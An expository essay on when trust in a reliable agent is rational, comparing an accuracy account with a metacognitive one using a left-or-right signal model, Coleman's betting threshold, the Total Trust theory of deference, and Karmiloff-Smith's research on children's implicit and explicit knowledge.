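# Trust in a reliable agent: accuracy, self-assessment, and knowledge in a system versus knowledge for the system

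## What do the two accounts of trust disagree about?

Trust is a relation between a truster, an agent and a task, which philosophers write as "H trusts A to do X". A patient may trust a surgeon to remove her appendix without trusting him to invest her savings. Because A might fail, trust always carries some risk for H. The two accounts disagree about when it is rational for H to take that risk, which is a question for epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and rational belief. On the first account, trust is rational when A is right often enough. The second also requires A to be able to tell when it is likely to be right. Ioan Muntean, a philosopher at the University of North Carolina, Asheville, set out both accounts and argued for the second in *A Metacognitive Approach to Trust and a Case Study* (2019). He used artificial agents as his test case but meant the definitions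 to cover people as well.

Some philosophers dispute that trust always involves a task. Paul Faulkner objects that an infant seems to trust its mother without any particular task in mind, in a debate summarised in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*. Most writers still treat the three-part relation, in which one party trusts another to do something, as basic. It suits questions about when trust is rational, because the same agent can be excellent at one task and hopeless at another.

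### Trust and reliance

People rely on chairs, bridges and the weather, but few would say they trust the weather. Most philosophers hold that trust is reliance plus something more, but they disagree about what else it requires. Annette Baier thinks it requires goodwill. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), she recalls that Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If Kant had slept in one morning, they might have felt disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because they were counting on his routine and not on his concern for them. Similarly, a customer can rely on a shopkeeper's love of profit to keep poison off the shelves, but she trusts him only if she also counts on his wanting her to come to no harm.

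Karen Jones argued in 1996 that only things with wills can have goodwill, so only things with wills are appropriate to trust. She used "will" broadly enough to include firms and government bodies, but she treated machines as things we merely rely on.

Katherine Hawley kept the distinction between trust and reliance but dropped the requirement of goodwill. In her view, H trusts A only where A has made a commitment. If a colleague always brings too much lunch and H eats the leftovers, H merely relies on him, because he has promised nothing. If the two have agreed to eat together, H may fairly expect an apology if the colleague brings no food one day. Hawley also compares leaving a vase with a person to leaving it on a shelf. The owner may feel betrayed if the person breaks it, but betrayal is the wrong response if the shelf gives way. Muntean adds in a note that the owner may feel something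 similar towards whoever designed or assembled the shelf.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* collects the main counterexamples to the view that trust is reliance on another's goodwill. People trust strangers without assuming that the strangers wish them well, and a confidence trickster relies on his victim's goodwill without trusting the victim. The article also distinguishes A's competence from A's willingness, both of which H counts on. Goodwill, commitment and the other candidates for what trust adds to reliance mostly concern willingness, whereas the two accounts that Muntean compares concern competence. They address errors such as a surgeon misreading a scan, which can happen even when the surgeon cares deeply about the patient.

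Because of this narrowing, neither account explains betrayal. Faulkner calls trust predictive when H relies on A and believes that A will do the job, and affective when H also holds that A *ought* to prove dependable. Only affective trust can be betrayed. Someone who thinks that real trust requires goodwill can read both accounts as accounts of predictive trust without changing what the two disagree about.

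### Muntean's proposal

Muntean wrote the paper for the 2019 conference on Computer Ethics – Philosophical Enquiry. He lists a companion piece, *Metacognition of trust* (2021), as presented at the same conference. It compares trusting an artificial agent with accepting a scientific theory without direct evidence for it. In both cases H has to decide based on what H knows about the source.

Muntean's main aim was to find common ground between the way people trust one another and the way they could trust artificial agents, so he had to reject the view that only persons can be trusted. He observes that restrictive definitions share a template, on which to trust A is to rely on A and to believe that A has X, where X is some superior capacity such as goodwill or moral responsibility. Muntean keeps the template but takes X to be A's ability to monitor its own thinking. He draws on virtue epistemology,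 which treats knowledge as the product of a competence, particularly the work of Ernest Sosa and J. Adam Carter, and he connects their ideas to measurements from cognitive science. In a later unpublished paper, *Trust and artificial agency* (2022), he keeps this requirement and discusses others, including trust in an agent's makers and the reliability of its training data.

Self-monitoring does not distinguish trust from reliance, as goodwill was supposed to. If Hawley's shelf had a strain gauge and a warning lamp, it would monitor itself in a small way, but an owner who felt betrayed by it would be just as confused as before. The proposal is more plausible as a condition on when trust is *rational*, and ordinary trust already contains something like it. Baier gives the example of asking strangers for directions in a foreign city. She writes that we trust them either to direct us correctly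 or to tell us that they do not know the way. A stranger who always points confidently down some street may usually be right, but never tells us when they do not know the way.

### Accuracy, confidence and metacognition

The argument depends on six terms.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Degree of belief | How strongly someone holds a claim to be true, on a scale from 0 to 1 | H gives 0.7 to the claim that A's next answer will be correct |
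| Accuracy | The probability that A's answer matches the world, which H can estimate from the share of correct answers | A answers 84 questions in 100 correctly |
| Confidence | A's own estimate of the probability that its answer is correct | A answers "left" and puts its chance of being right at 0.9 |
| Calibration | The match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct | Of the answers to which A gives 0.6, six in ten are correct |
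| Discrimination | How well confidence separates A's correct answers from its wrong ones | A witness is sure when she is right and hesitates when she is wrong |
| Metacognition | The monitoring and control of one's own cognitive processes | A student notices that a chapter has not sunk in and reads it again |

Calibration and discrimination are easy to confuse, but an agent can have either without the other. In *How to measure metacognition*, Fleming and Lau (2014), who call discrimination "sensitivity", imagine a person who gets 60 per cent of the questions right on a general knowledge test. She rates each correct answer as 90 per cent likely to be right and each error as 80 per cent likely. Her calibration is poor, since her average confidence is 86 per cent, but her discrimination is perfect because anyone who learned her habits could pick out every mistake. Someone who also gets 60 per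 cent right but says "60 per cent" after every answer is perfectly calibrated, yet his confidence doesn't help anyone find his errors. A truster who must take an agent's numbers at face value therefore needs calibration, while one who has time to learn how often the agent is right at each level of confidence can make good use of discrimination alone.

There is also some doubt about what human confidence measures. People usually assume that it tracks the probability of being correct, but the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a rival view that it tracks self-consistency, or how reliably a person would give the same answer again. In some experiments, people's confidence in an answer predicted how many others would choose it, whether or not the answer was right. If the rival view holds for some task, an agent may be confident in a wrong answer because it would give that answer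 every time.

Muntean takes the structure of metacognition from the psychologist Thomas Nelson, who developed the scheme with Louis Narens. In *Metamemory*, Nelson and Narens (1990) divide cognitive processes into an object-level, where remembering or perceiving happens, and a meta-level. The meta-level contains a model of the object-level, but not the other way around. Information flowing up lets the meta-level monitor the object-level, and information flowing down lets it control the object-level by starting, continuing or stopping an activity there. Nelson and Narens compare monitoring to listening through a telephone handset and control to speaking into it.

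A student revising for an exam monitors her learning when she judges how well she has learned an item, and controls it when she uses that judgment to decide whether to keep studying the item or move on. She may do both badly. In an experiment that Nelson and Narens describe, Nelson and a colleague told college students to study each item until they were sure of recalling it perfectly. The students then recalled 49 per cent of the items. They had monitored their learning and acted on the result, but their monitoring was wrong. So the metacognitive account must require that A's view of its own reliability is informative, and not merely that A has such a view.

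Metacognition in this sense may demand less than self-consciousness. Muntean says it may be unique to humans, though he notes that psychologists still debate this. The evidence has since moved against uniqueness. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, there is now a stronger consensus that many animal tests show a practical form of metacognition, in which an animal turns down a trial it would probably fail. Children of 20 months turn to a caregiver for help when they cannot remember where a toy is. Some theorists reply that simple learning from reward explains such behaviour, and that metacognition requires a judgement about one's own mind. Muntean needs the broader definition, or something near it. If only creatures able to think about their own minds had metacognition, his requirement would exclude most of the agents he hoped to include.

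### The left-or-right case

One small case is enough to compare the two accounts. An object points either left (−1) or right (+1). A cannot observe the direction directly, but receives a signal, a number drawn from a normal distribution (the bell curve) centred on the true value, with standard deviation sigma. A answers "right" if the signal is positive and "left" if it is not. Noise sometimes gives the signal the wrong sign, and A then answers incorrectly. A makes fewer mistakes when sigma is smaller. It answers correctly about 84 per cent of the time when sigma is 1 and about 69 per cent when sigma is 2.

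Muntean took the set-up from research on perception, where volunteers judge which way something on a screen is facing or moving. He also places a separate noisy observation between the object and the signal. The comparison does not need this observation, and one of his main sources, Fleming and Daw's *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* (2017), leaves it out. Fleming and Daw define confidence in the same terms as the case, as the agent's degree of belief that its choice matched the true state of the world.

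Muntean's first definition, the accuracy account, makes H's trust in A rational when the probability that A represents the world correctly reaches a threshold. His second, the metacognitive account, makes it rational when the probability that A's answer is right is at least as high after taking A's confidence into account as it was before. He links the first to knowledge that is merely *in* a system and the second to knowledge *for* the system, a contrast he borrows from Andy Clark and Annette Karmiloff-Smith. Unlike the first definition, the second sets no minimum probability of being right, so a rather poor agent could satisfy it.

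In the second definition, Muntean describes the improvement in one sentence as a gain in H's degrees of belief and in the next as a gain in the accuracy of A's representation. In the left-or-right case, the first gain can occur without the second. A answers by the sign of the signal whether or not it reports any confidence, so the report cannot make its answers more accurate, but H can still use it to decide which answers to rely on.

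Suppose H can choose between two agents. The first has a sigma of about 0.78, is right 90 per cent of the time, and answers only "left" or "right". The second has a sigma of 1 and is right 84 per cent of the time, but it adds "unsure" when its signal falls within 0.62 of zero, which happens on about 30 per cent of questions. Under the accuracy account with a threshold of 85 per cent, H may trust the first agent but not the second. The metacognitive account favours the second, because the first reports no confidence to assess.

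If H must act on every answer immediately, H does better to follow the accuracy account, because the first agent makes 10 errors in 100 and the second makes 16. But if H can settle 30 of the questions by another, infallible means, the second agent becomes more useful. About 11 of its 16 errors are among the answers it marked as unsure, so H checks those and is left with 5. The first agent doesn't mark the answers it is unsure of, so H can only check 30 at random, which leaves 7 errors on average. The second agent is useful here because it can suspend judgement, an ability that Muntean counts as something more than good performance. However, if the first agent were right more than about 92.5 per cent of the time, it would leave H with fewer errors than the second, even after the checks.

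## How does the accuracy account define trust, and what sets the threshold?

Muntean writes the accuracy account as an inequality. H's trust in A is rational when

P(a = w, a, M, θ, X_act) ≥ T_acc

| Symbol | Meaning | In the left-or-right case |
|---|---|---|
| w | The true state of the world | −1 (left) or +1 (right) |
| a | A's output, which Muntean calls its action | The answer "left" or "right" |
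| a = w | The output matches the world | The answer is correct |
| M | A's model of how the world produces what A observes | The signal is the true value plus normally distributed noise |
| θ | The parameters of that model | Sigma, the size of the noise |
| X_act | The internal variable that decides the output | The signal |
| T_acc | The threshold | For example, 0.85 |

Muntean does not say how high the threshold should be. The left-hand side of the printed formula also doesn't match his description of it. He calls it a conditional probability, the probability of one thing given some others, which is written with a vertical bar after the first term. The printed formula has only commas, which makes it a joint probability, the probability that everything on the list happens together.

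### Three ways to read the formula

The joint reading does not work, because a continuous signal has zero probability of taking any exact value. The formula can only give a density, which depends on the units used to measure the signal. Suppose sigma is 1 and A receives a signal of exactly 1. The density is about 0.20. If H measured the signal in units a tenth of the size, the density would fall to 0.02, although A's answers would be just as good. No threshold on this density could therefore separate reliable agents from unreliable ones.

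Putting the conditioning bar back gives P(a = w | a, M, θ, X_act), the probability that this particular answer is right given the signal behind it. If left and right are equally likely beforehand and sigma is 1, an answer has a 55 per cent chance of being right when the signal is 0.1, 88 per cent when it is 1 and 98 per cent when it is 2. This reading matches Muntean's words, but the quantity is already known as first-order confidence, an estimate of correctness that an agent computes from the same signal that produced its answer. An accuracy account that used it would already contain the confidence that the metacognitive account is meant to add. H would also need to see A's signals to apply it.

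P(a = w | M, θ) is best read without conditioning on the signal, as the long-run share of A's answers that are correct over all the signals A receives. This reading fits Muntean's statement that the definition makes no metacognitive demand on A, and H can estimate this share from outside by checking answers. The share is also the average of the probabilities that A is correct given each signal. When sigma is 1, those probabilities range from just over 50 per cent to nearly 100 per cent and average 84 per cent.

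Halving sigma to 0.5 raises the average to 98 per cent, because A is then wrong only when the noise pushes the signal more than two standard deviations in the wrong direction. An agent meets a threshold of 0.85 only if its sigma is below about 0.96.

### Learning an agent's accuracy from its record

H seldom knows sigma. In Muntean's account, H starts with a prior degree of belief about A's accuracy and updates it as A acts, but he doesn't work through an example. Suppose H starts with a uniform prior, which treats every accuracy between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then checks 20 answers and finds 17 correct. By Bayes' theorem, H's expected value for A's accuracy is (17 + 1) / (20 + 2), or about 0.82, which is also the probability H should give to the next answer being correct. It is slightly lower than the observed 0.85 because the prior pulls the estimate towards 0.5.

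After only twenty answers, however, H should still be quite unsure of A's true accuracy. If the threshold is 0.8, H's expected value for A's accuracy exceeds it, but the same calculation gives only about a 63 per cent probability that A's true accuracy does.

A longer record reduces this uncertainty. An agent with 170 correct answers out of 200 has an expected accuracy of 0.85, and the probability that its true accuracy exceeds 0.8 is about 96 per cent. Expected accuracy and the probability of exceeding 0.8 can rank agents differently. An agent with 10 correct answers out of 10 has a higher expected accuracy, 0.92, but only a 91 per cent probability of exceeding 0.8.

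For a single decision, the threshold should apply to the expected accuracy, because that is H's chance of getting a correct answer this time. H should therefore put the next question to the agent with 10 out of 10. The probability that the true accuracy exceeds the threshold matters more when H makes a commitment that is hard to reverse. If a hospital signs a contract for 50,000 scans and the true accuracy turns out to be low, it will suffer the same shortfall repeatedly. The risk is smaller if the hospital can monitor the results and cancel.

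The formula also leaves unclear whether its probability is objective or H's own estimate. In *Conceptualizing and Measuring Trust and Trustworthiness* (2014), the political scientist Paul Bauer defines trustworthiness as the objective probability that an agent will do what the truster prefers, and trust as the truster's subjective estimate of that probability. Muntean describes trust as H's degree of belief about A's accuracy, but his definition mentions only the probability that A's representation is accurate. If this probability is objective, someone who picks an agent at random trusts it rationally whenever it happens to be accurate enough. If it is subjective and H may believe anything, wishful thinking is enough to make trust rational. The account is most plausible if the probability is the degree of belief that H's evidence about A supports.

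### What sets the threshold

In 1988 the sociologist Diego Gambetta defined trust as a threshold, and his definition is widely cited. In a passage that Bauer quotes, he calls trust "a particular level of the subjective probability" with which one agent assesses another. *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability* (Castelfranchi and Falcone, 2000) quotes another passage to criticise it. In that passage, Gambetta says we trust someone when we think he is likely enough to act to our benefit, or at least not to our harm, that we would consider cooperating with him. The definition sets no value for that threshold.

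A rule from another sociologist, James Coleman, fills the gap. Coleman, in *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems* (1981/82), treats the decision to trust as a bet. The truster gains G if the agent proves trustworthy, which has probability P, and loses L if it does not. Both amounts are measured against what would have happened without trust. The truster's expected profit is P × G − (1 − P) × L, which is positive when

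P / (1 − P) > L / G

The odds of success must be greater than the ratio of loss to gain, so the threshold for P is L / (L + G). If the possible loss is nine times the possible gain, H needs a probability above 0.9. If the two are equal, H needs a probability above 0.5. If the loss is only a third of the gain, the threshold is 0.25, so H should rely on an agent that is right 30 per cent of the time.

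| Sigma | Accuracy | H should rely on A if the loss is less than |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 43 times the gain |
| 1 | 0.84 | 5.3 times the gain |
| 2 | 0.69 | 2.2 times the gain |

In Coleman's main example, a Norwegian shipowner telephoned Hambros, a London merchant bank, one Friday afternoon because an Amsterdam shipyard would not release his ship without £200,000 in cash. Within minutes, and without a contract, the manager of the bank's Norwegian department had arranged the payment. He knew exactly what the bank could lose, but its potential gain was future business from the shipowner, which is harder to value. If that business was worth £50,000, the manager needed a probability of repayment above 0.8. If it was worth £10,000, he needed more than 0.95. So H may be unsure of the threshold as well as of the agent.

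The rule also shows when H should look for more information. Coleman says that a truster seeks information to move the estimate of P well above or below the point of indifference. For the agent with 17 correct answers in 20 and a loss four times the gain, the threshold is 0.8. H should rely on it, but one more mistake would lower its expected accuracy to 0.78 and reverse the decision. If the loss only equalled the gain, reversing the decision would take 15 mistakes in a row. H therefore has good reason to keep testing in the first case and little reason in the second. Castelfranchi and Falcone add that gathering evidence takes effort, and that a truster who keeps gathering it when it is no longer worth the effort is also making a mistake.

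H can also lower the threshold by reducing the possible loss. In another of Coleman's examples, a farmer takes his hay baler to help a neighbour he has never met, hoping for help in return one day. He drives the machine himself, so he risks an afternoon's work but little damage to his equipment. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, beyond some point, the more H monitors and constrains A, the less H trusts A.

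Two complications affect the rule. First, the stakes can change P as well as the threshold. Bauer imagines Peter lending John 20 euros, which John can easily repay. If the loan were $50,000, Peter would have more to lose, and John would also be less likely to repay it. A record built on small loans may therefore be a poor guide to large ones. Second, Coleman assumes a truster who neither likes nor dislikes risk. Castelfranchi and Falcone think some possible losses are too great to accept, however unlikely they are and however large the gain, and for a truster with such a limit, no accuracy short of certainty is high enough.

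There is no single value of T_acc for an agent. With the same record, an agent can deserve H's reliance for one decision and not for another, depending on the stakes, so the accuracy account is incomplete without them.

### Is a probability enough?

Bauer discusses two objections to treating trust as a probability. The first is that trust is supposed to involve risk, but there seems to be no risk left if H gives A a probability of 1. Bauer replies that H's estimate may be wrong, so the real risk remains. The second is that people don't calculate when they trust. Bauer replies that measuring a belief as a probability implies nothing about how the person reached it, and that the belief may be badly biased.

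Castelfranchi and Falcone, who worked on cognitive models at Italy's National Research Council, treat trust as a set of beliefs about the agent and the situation, from which a subjective probability is derived. They agree with the economist Oliver Williamson that if trust were only that probability, the word would be redundant. They calculate H's degree of trust by multiplying the strengths of three beliefs: that A has the opportunity to do the task, that A is able to do it, and that A will do it. They assume that the three are independent.

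Suppose one plumber is very able (0.9) but may not turn up (0.6), while another is very likely to try (0.9) but less able (0.6). If both have the opportunity, both score 0.54. Castelfranchi and Falcone argue that H might reasonably treat them differently, and would certainly need different remedies. A bonus might get the first plumber to turn up, but it wouldn't make the second more able. They also point out that H can't work out from the score alone what information to look for. A father who worries about the boy walking his daughter home, for example, asks about the boy's character.

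They are right about remedies and evidence, but neither point defeats the accuracy account. The account is about when trust is rational, and it can leave open what trust consists of. If the two plumbers offer the same chance of a working tap and the same loss if they fail, H has no reason to prefer one for today's job. If H would mind being stood up more than a botched repair, the losses are not the same, and Coleman's rule already includes that difference in L.

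One belief on their list, that A knows it can do the task, anticipates Muntean. H should hold this belief because it is hard to trust someone "who does not trust himself". An accuracy theorist can treat self-confidence as evidence of accuracy, since a nervous surgeon may operate less well, but one with an excellent record would still pass the accuracy test.

Intent raises a harder problem, because an informant who knows the answer may choose to give a false one. *Epistemic trust* (Shafto, Eaves and colleagues, 2012) models how young children handle this. In the model, a child hears an informant name an object and reasons backwards from the word to infer together the object's true name, whether the informant is knowledgeable, and whether the informant means to help. The model assumes that a knowledgeable informant always has the right belief and an ignorant one has a random belief. A helpful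 informant chooses the word most likely to lead the child to share the informant's belief, while an unhelpful one tries to prevent this.

Shafto and colleagues tested the model, which tracks both an informant's knowledge and intent, against published experiments with four-year-olds. In one, by Mascaro and Sperber, an informant looked under two cups to see which hid a sweet. A puppet then warned the child that the informant was "a big liar". When the informant pointed to a cup, the four-year-olds tended to choose the other one. A model that tracks only knowledge would predict that they choose the cup the informant pointed to, because they knew the informant had seen where the sweet was. Across the experiments, models with only knowledge or only intent failed to reproduce the children's behaviour, whereas the model with both succeeded.

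The accuracy account measures what A says, not what A knows. A habitual liar has an accuracy near zero, so on this account H should not trust him. His answers are still very useful to H, because the sweet is almost always under the other cup. An ignorant informant who is right half the time is more accurate than the liar but gives H no help, so low accuracy doesn't imply low information.

The main difficulty is selective lying. An informant who tells the truth about small things, and lies only when he has something to gain, can build up an excellent record. H's estimate from that record is then wrong for exactly the case that matters. To judge whether the record applies to the next case, H has to consider why A has been accurate so far, including what A wants.

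The same thing can happen without any ill will, because an agent with a good average can still do badly in some conditions. Suppose A judges left and right from a distance. In clear weather its sigma is 0.5 and it is right 98 per cent of the time, but in fog its sigma is 4 and it is right only 60 per cent of the time. If one day in five is foggy, its overall accuracy is just over 90 per cent, which passes the threshold when the loss is nine times the gain. With £1 to gain and £9 to lose, H would make about 1.5p per answer by relying on A every day. By relying on A only in clear weather, H would make about 62p per day, averaged over all days. If H moved to a place where half the days are foggy, A's accuracy would drop to 79 per cent without any change in A.

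An accuracy theorist can reply that H should trust A *to judge left and right in clear weather* and keep a separate record for fog. This is a good reply when H can see the fog, but dividing the record leaves fewer cases in each part. Of 20 answers, only about four would come from foggy days. H also has to know which conditions matter. If only A's own signals show that conditions are bad, H needs some report from A, and the case for the metacognitive account starts from that need.

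### Deferring to a source without a threshold

Coleman measures gain and loss against what H would have done without trusting. That suggests a different test, in which H compares A's judgement with H's own instead of requiring a minimum accuracy. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues develop a theory of this kind in *Deference Done Better* (2021) for sources that give probabilities. They call these sources experts, whether they are people or bodies of evidence. They say H defers to an expert when, for any decision, H would rather have it made using the expert's probabilities than H's own. They compare this to giving someone power of attorney.

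They prove that this preference is equivalent to a condition called Total Trust. For example, if H learned that the expert's estimate of tomorrow's rainfall was at least 20 millimetres, H's own estimate should then be at least 20 millimetres too. The same must hold for every quantity and at every level, high or low, so the level is not a standard for the expert to reach.

They also prove that H totally trusts an expert's estimate of a quantity if and only if H expects that estimate to be more accurate than H's own on every reasonable measure of accuracy. The exception is when H is certain that the two estimates coincide, and so expects them to be equally accurate. A measure is reasonable if anyone who uses it expects their own estimate to score better than any other particular number.

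The word "every" is essential because greater accuracy on only one measure does not justify handing over all decisions to a source. One popular measure, the Brier score, is the squared distance between a probability and the truth. Dorst and colleagues describe a case in which H expects the expert to have the better Brier score on every proposition but still should not defer, because on learning that the expert gives some possibility a probability of at least 0.9, H would give it only 0.8.

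The theory was designed for experts who are unsure of their own expertise, whom the paper calls modest. An older principle, Reflection, requires H to adopt whatever probabilities the expert turns out to have. H cannot do this with a modest expert, because once H learns the expert's probabilities, H is certain what they are and the expert is not, so the two cannot agree about everything.

For example, suppose that either *a* or *b* is true and H is undecided. If *a* is true, the expert gives *a* 0.9, and if *b* is true, the expert gives *b* 0.8. H knows all this. On hearing "0.9 for *a*", H can conclude that *a* is certainly true, because the expert says this only when it is. Reflection would require H to adopt 0.9, but Total Trust allows H to be more confident than the expert. H is still right to prefer the expert's judgement to an even split, because it is closer to the truth whichever is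 true.

A weaker replacement, New Reflection, requires H to adopt the opinions the expert would have after learning what its own opinions are. This permits modesty, but also absurd deference. Dorst and colleagues imagine a source that always gives 0.2 to whichever of two possibilities is true. H would lose every even-money bet made on its advice, yet H can still defer to it by New Reflection's standard. Total Trust rules out such deference and also limits how an expert can be modest. In one of their examples with three possibilities, nobody can totally trust the source once a sixteenth of the probability is moved from one wrong possibility to another.

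In the left-or-right case, suppose H has no opinion about the direction. One agent is right 98 per cent of the time and always claims to be certain. Another is right 69 per cent of the time and always gives its answer a probability of 0.69. According to the theory, H can totally trust the second agent on this question but not the first, even though the first is more accurate. Suppose a bet wins £1 if the answer is right and loses £100 if it is wrong. The first agent would take the bet every time, losing H about £1.02 on average, while the second would refuse it. Yet if H simply needs one answer to act on, the first agent is much the better choice. H can also use it safely for bets by treating its "certain" as 0.98, provided that H knows its record.

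Total Trust doesn't require perfect calibration. Dorst and colleagues give an example with four equally likely cases, in which a claim is true in the first two. The expert is sure the claim is true in the first case and sure it is false in the fourth. In the second and third cases, the expert gives it a probability of 0.6, although it is true in only one of them. H should still let the expert decide any bet on the claim. Suppose a ticket costs 55p and pays £1 if the claim is true. H alone would decline it, whereas the expert would buy it in the first three cases and make H about 9p on average. H would do better still, making about 11p on average, by seeing the expert's probability before deciding and treating 0.6 as 0.5.

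## What does it mean for knowledge to be in a system but not for it?

An agent that judges left and right in fog receives widely scattered signals, and the scatter is evidence that many of its answers are wrong. If the agent uses each signal only to pick an answer, that evidence goes unused. In Muntean's terms, it is knowledge *in* the system but not *for* it. The contrast comes from *The Cognizer's Innards* (1993), in which the philosopher Andy Clark and the developmental psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith tried to explain how children get from doing something well to understanding what they do.

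### "To the system" and "for the system"

Clark and Karmiloff-Smith wrote of knowledge "to" a system rather than "for" it. *Learning and Labeling* (Dennett, 1993), a commentary on their paper, quotes them as saying that what a neural network learns is "knowledge in the system, but it is not yet knowledge to the system". In *Précis of Beyond modularity* (1994), a summary of her 1992 book, Karmiloff-Smith again used "to", writing that information in a cognitive system gradually becomes "explicit knowledge to that system".

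Knowledge can be in a system without being for it. Dennett's example is the newly hatched cuckoo, which pushes the other eggs out of the nest. The evolutionary reason for this is obvious to us, but "it is nothing to the cuckoo". In one ordinary sense, the chick's skill is still *for* the chick, because the chick benefits from it. So Muntean's "for" has to mean that the system can use the knowledge as knowledge, not merely that it benefits from having it.

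Muntean also leaves out the words "not yet". Clark and Karmiloff-Smith describe a gradual process that can be further along for one skill than for another. Muntean turns it into a division between two kinds of knowledge, which suits a definition that an agent either meets or fails. If Clark and Karmiloff-Smith are right, some of an agent's knowledge may be knowledge for the agent, to some extent and on some tasks.

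### Why a trained network cannot take its knowledge apart

A neural network is a set of simple units joined by connections of varying strength. Training adjusts the strengths slightly after each example until the outputs are mostly right. Training therefore spreads what the network learns from one example over many connections, and each connection holds a little of what the network learned from many examples. Clark and Karmiloff-Smith, quoted by Dennett, say that this interweaving makes it "practically impossible" to use the parts of the knowledge independently.

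The psychologist James McClelland had built a network of this kind to judge which side of a balance scale would go down. Like children, it first relied on the number of weights on each side and later also used their distance from the middle. But it could not transfer what it had learned about distance to a second network, such as one learning why a long spanner loosens a bolt more easily than a short one. In *Representational Redescription*, McClelland (2021) recalls presenting the model at Oxford in 1987. Karmiloff-Smith told him afterwards that he had dealt with implicit knowledge but not with what she considered the more important part.

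People have interwoven knowledge too. Someone who has used the same door code for years may be unable to name its third digit without moving her fingers over an imaginary keypad, because she has to go through the whole sequence to get at one part of it.

Such knowledge is not completely tied to the activity in which it was learned. Dennett points out in a note that a trained pianist who has practised only with his hands will probably find an organ's pedals easier than a beginner would. He adds that, as Karl Lashley showed, a rat in a maze learns, roughly, how to get to the food, and not just a series of leg movements.

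### From implicit to reportable knowledge

Karmiloff-Smith called her process representational redescription. A child first builds a procedure that works. The child's mind then re-represents what the procedure contains in a form that other processes can use, and later redescribes the result in turn. It keeps the earlier versions, so a practised skill remains available for ordinary use. In another commentary, *Cognizers' Innards and Connectionist Nets*, the psychologist Adele Abrahamsen (1993) set out the levels of redescription and illustrated them with an imaginary girl, Paloma, who is learning to draw people. The ages below are the ones Abrahamsen found across several of Karmiloff-Smith's domains.

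| Level | Usual age | What the child can do with the knowledge | Paloma's drawings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit (I) | 3–4 | Run the procedure as a whole | Her usual person |
| First explicit level (E1) | 5 | Work on separate parts of it, without being able to describe them | A person with the left leg missing |
| Later explicit levels (E+) | 6–7 | Think consciously about the parts and report them | A person with an arm and a leg swapped |

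Karmiloff-Smith thought that children go through this sequence anew in each area of knowledge, rather than in general stages of childhood. In her view, success prompts the reorganisation, because a child begins to reorganise a procedure only after mastering it, even though nothing has gone wrong. Abrahamsen doubted that the timing is quite so separate, since children go through the sequence at similar ages in different areas.

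McClelland retells an example of Karmiloff-Smith's from French, in which *un mouchoir* can mean either "a handkerchief" or "one handkerchief". Young children use the phrase correctly for both. Later, some of them invent *un de mouchoir* for "one handkerchief", as if to mark a difference they have just noticed. Later still, they return to *un mouchoir* for both meanings, but on Karmiloff-Smith's account they now represent the phrase differently than they did at the start.

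This is a problem for a truster who has only a record of answers. The youngest and oldest children produce the same correct phrases, and the children in between make more mistakes even though they are progressing. To find out which kind of knowledge a child has, H would need a task that requires the child to use the knowledge in a new way.

### Balancing blocks

Karmiloff-Smith ran a study of this sort in 1974, *If you want to get ahead, get a theory*, with Bärbel Inhelder, a colleague of Jean Piaget in Geneva. They asked 44 schoolchildren aged four and a half to nearly nine and a half to balance blocks on a narrow metal bar, and saw 23 of them again about a year later. Some blocks had evenly spread weight and balanced at the middle. Others were visibly lopsided because another block was glued on, and some had metal hidden inside one end. One type would not balance without a counterweight.

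Many of the four- to six-year-olds began by putting a block down anywhere and letting go. When it fell, they put it back and pressed hard above the point of contact, as if driving in a nail. This did not help much, but it let them feel how the block resisted. They then tried the block lengthwise, widthwise and on end, and often kept exploring after they had succeeded.

Larsen, Venkadasalam and Ganea (2020), in *Prompting Children's Belief Revision About Balance Through Primary and Secondary Sources*, summarise the study's findings by age. Children under six generally balanced both even and lopsided blocks by trial and error. At about six, they began to place every block at its geometric centre, which works for even blocks but fails for lopsided ones. At seven or eight, they took account of how the weight was distributed and could balance both kinds. Performance on the lopsided blocks therefore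 got worse before it improved.

The six-year-olds had acquired what Karmiloff-Smith and Inhelder call a theory-in-action, an implicit idea that guides what a child does. They expected blocks to balance at the middle, so a lopsided block that balanced somewhere else contradicted their theory, whereas a child who only wanted the block to stay up would have counted it as a success. Children tended to treat such blocks as exceptions, and when they did take the blocks seriously, they made up a separate theory for them.

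An agent can become less accurate while its knowledge becomes more available to it. If H needed someone to balance a lopsided block, H would do better to ask a patient four-year-old than a six-year-old with a theory, even though the six-year-old has more general knowledge and can apply it to a block she has never touched.

The study was exploratory: Karmiloff-Smith and Inhelder did not fix the order of the blocks, and they formed and tested hypotheses about each child during the session. They also gave 22 of the children a different task, building toy railway circuits. Children who treated results as tests of a theory in one task sometimes treated them as plain successes or failures in the other, so a child can be at different points on different tasks.

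Later work supports the broad sequence but suggests that its stages are less distinct. Weber, Reuter and Leuchter (2020) also describe children acquiring a centre theory as they get older. Larsen and her colleagues gave 102 five-year-olds pairs of objects to place on a beam, some pairs equal in weight and some unequal. They found an intermediate group that had one theory for equal weights and another for unequal weights, and one of the two theories was wrong. They had already excluded 15 other five-year-olds who got everything right at the start.

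The dip at six is also weaker evidence for redescription than it looks. It shows that children begin to apply a general rule too widely, but they could have learned that rule from the many ordinary objects that balance at the middle rather than by re-representing their earlier successes. McClelland's network went through a similar series of rules on the balance scale without redescribing anything.

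### Drawing a man who does not exist

*Constraints on representational change* (Karmiloff-Smith, 1990) tests more directly whether children can access the parts of a skill. Karmiloff-Smith asked 54 children aged 4 to 11 to draw a house and then a house that does not exist, and did the same with a man and an animal. All the children could draw the ordinary versions, but to draw the nonexistent ones they had to interfere with a procedure that normally ran by itself.

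She concluded that young children store such a procedure as a list in a fixed order. They can alter it at the edges but find it hard to interrupt it halfway through. As they get older, they can rearrange the parts and combine them with parts of other things.

Later studies support the growth in flexibility more than the fixed list. Picard and Vinter (2005) reviewed these studies in *Activités de dessin et flexibilité représentationnelle* and agreed that children become better able to change their drawings with age. They also found that the wording of the instructions affects what children draw, and that order constrains children less than Karmiloff-Smith had supposed, although experimental results on this are mixed.

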